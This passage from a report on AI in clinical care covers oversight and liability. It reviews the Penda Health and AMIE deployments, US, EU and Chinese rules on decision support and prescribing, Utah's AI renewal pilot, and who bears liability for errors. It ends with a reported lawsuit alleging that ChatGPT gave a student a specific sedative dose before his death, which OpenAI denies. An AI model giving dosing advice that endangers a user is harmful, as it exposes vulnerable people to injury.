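In other deployments, clinicians have kept responsibility for every decision. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, introduced AI Consult, an LLM tool that checks a clinician's notes and flags possible errors. In a 2025 study of 39,849 visits, physicians who rated a sample of records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly. The Kenyan randomised trial described earlier also found no significant difference in treatment failure.

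Google's AMIE is a chatbot that takes a patient's history and suggests diagnoses. In a feasibility study reported in 2026, 100 patients used it before a primary care appointment while a human supervisor watched every conversation. The supervisor never had to stop a conversation, and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Because each patient then saw a clinician and the study had no comparison group, it couldn't show whether AMIE improved or worsened patients' health.

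Neither deployment tests what Utah plans for its later phases, in which most patients would receive a decision that no clinician had seen.

### US rules on decision support and prescribing

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a clinician's decision is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the clinician must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for this exemption.

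This condition concerns what the software allows a clinician to do. It doesn't require the clinician to check each answer or spend extra time on uncertain ones. A system could display its reasons, and a busy clinician could still approve its answers after a few seconds.

US law generally requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements for a pilot, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it did not plan to intervene. A state can't waive federal law, so the pilot also depends on the FDA not intervening. Utah officials say their agreements cover only state rules and don't affect the FDA's authority.

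The federal position may change. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in November that the FDA was considering whether AI-enabled medical devices need a new framework. Some medical AI falls outside the legal definition of a device, so the agency doesn't oversee it.

### The EU and China

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they should remain aware of automation bias. High-risk systems include AI for emergency patient triage and many AI medical devices.

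Article 14 doesn't require a clinician to approve every output or to review those with low agreement. Its requirement that two people confirm a result before anyone acts on it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database. A hospital could use an agreement rule to help meet its oversight duty, but it would also have to show that the people involved could recognise and correct errors.

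The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set its requirements to start on 2 August 2026 for systems such as those for emergency triage and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

Unlike Utah, China forbids the use of AI to generate prescriptions automatically, under its 2022 rules for online medical care. The Shanghai lawyer You Yunting told the business outlet Yicai that, under current law, medical AI is an assisting tool that can't issue a legally valid diagnosis or prescription by itself, and that a licensed physician must review, confirm and sign the document (吕, 林 and 陈, 2026, *患者自带AI诊断进诊室，医生为何先叹气？*).

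A signature requirement covers all errors, including the confident ones that an agreement rule misses. But it applies the same formal check to every case. If physicians have too little time, they may sign a wrong answer, as the trials of automation bias suggest. A hospital could combine the two rules by requiring a signature on everything and giving physicians more time for cases with low agreement.

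### Who is liable for an error

Utah's agreement on AI prescription renewals suspends some action by the state's licensing division, but patients can still sue if a renewal harms them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, and that companies must have malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

The named physician may still face less professional accountability than this suggests. Under Doctronic's agreement, the licensing division will not enforce rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician who serves only as the named prescriber and doesn't deal directly with the patient, although the office says that licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". A patient could still bring a claim, but the physician would have less reason to fear losing their licence over a renewal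 they hadn't checked.

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the malpractice clause and ending the limit for claims about renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgment that normally leads to malpractice liability.

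Elsewhere in the US, physicians and developers disagree about who should pay when an AI product injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association wants laws to protect physicians who use the product as intended. The association would hold the developer responsible and, where a hospital requires staff to use the product, possibly the hospital too. In an Alabama wrongful death case over a heart screening tool, however, the developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

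That case shows why a developer might want a clinician to approve each output even if the review rarely catches errors, since the approval can move responsibility away from the company. If an operator sent only low-agreement cases to clinicians, responsibility would be harder to assign, because nobody would have approved the high-agreement answers, including unanimous answers that are wrong.

A source named You told 吕 and colleagues that, in China, a hospital that adopts a harmful AI recommendation is the first party liable to the patient. The hospital can then seek compensation from the supplier if a defect in the product contributed to the harm. When a patient uses a chatbot directly, liability depends on factors such as the warnings it gave and how dangerous the question was. China has no specific liability rule for AI diagnosis and treatment, so courts apply general rules on fault.

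US courts have not yet settled a similar question. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, sued OpenAI in May 2026. They allege that ChatGPT named a specific dose of a sedative for their son even though it warned about drug combinations, and that he died after taking the sedative with alcohol. OpenAI denies the allegations.
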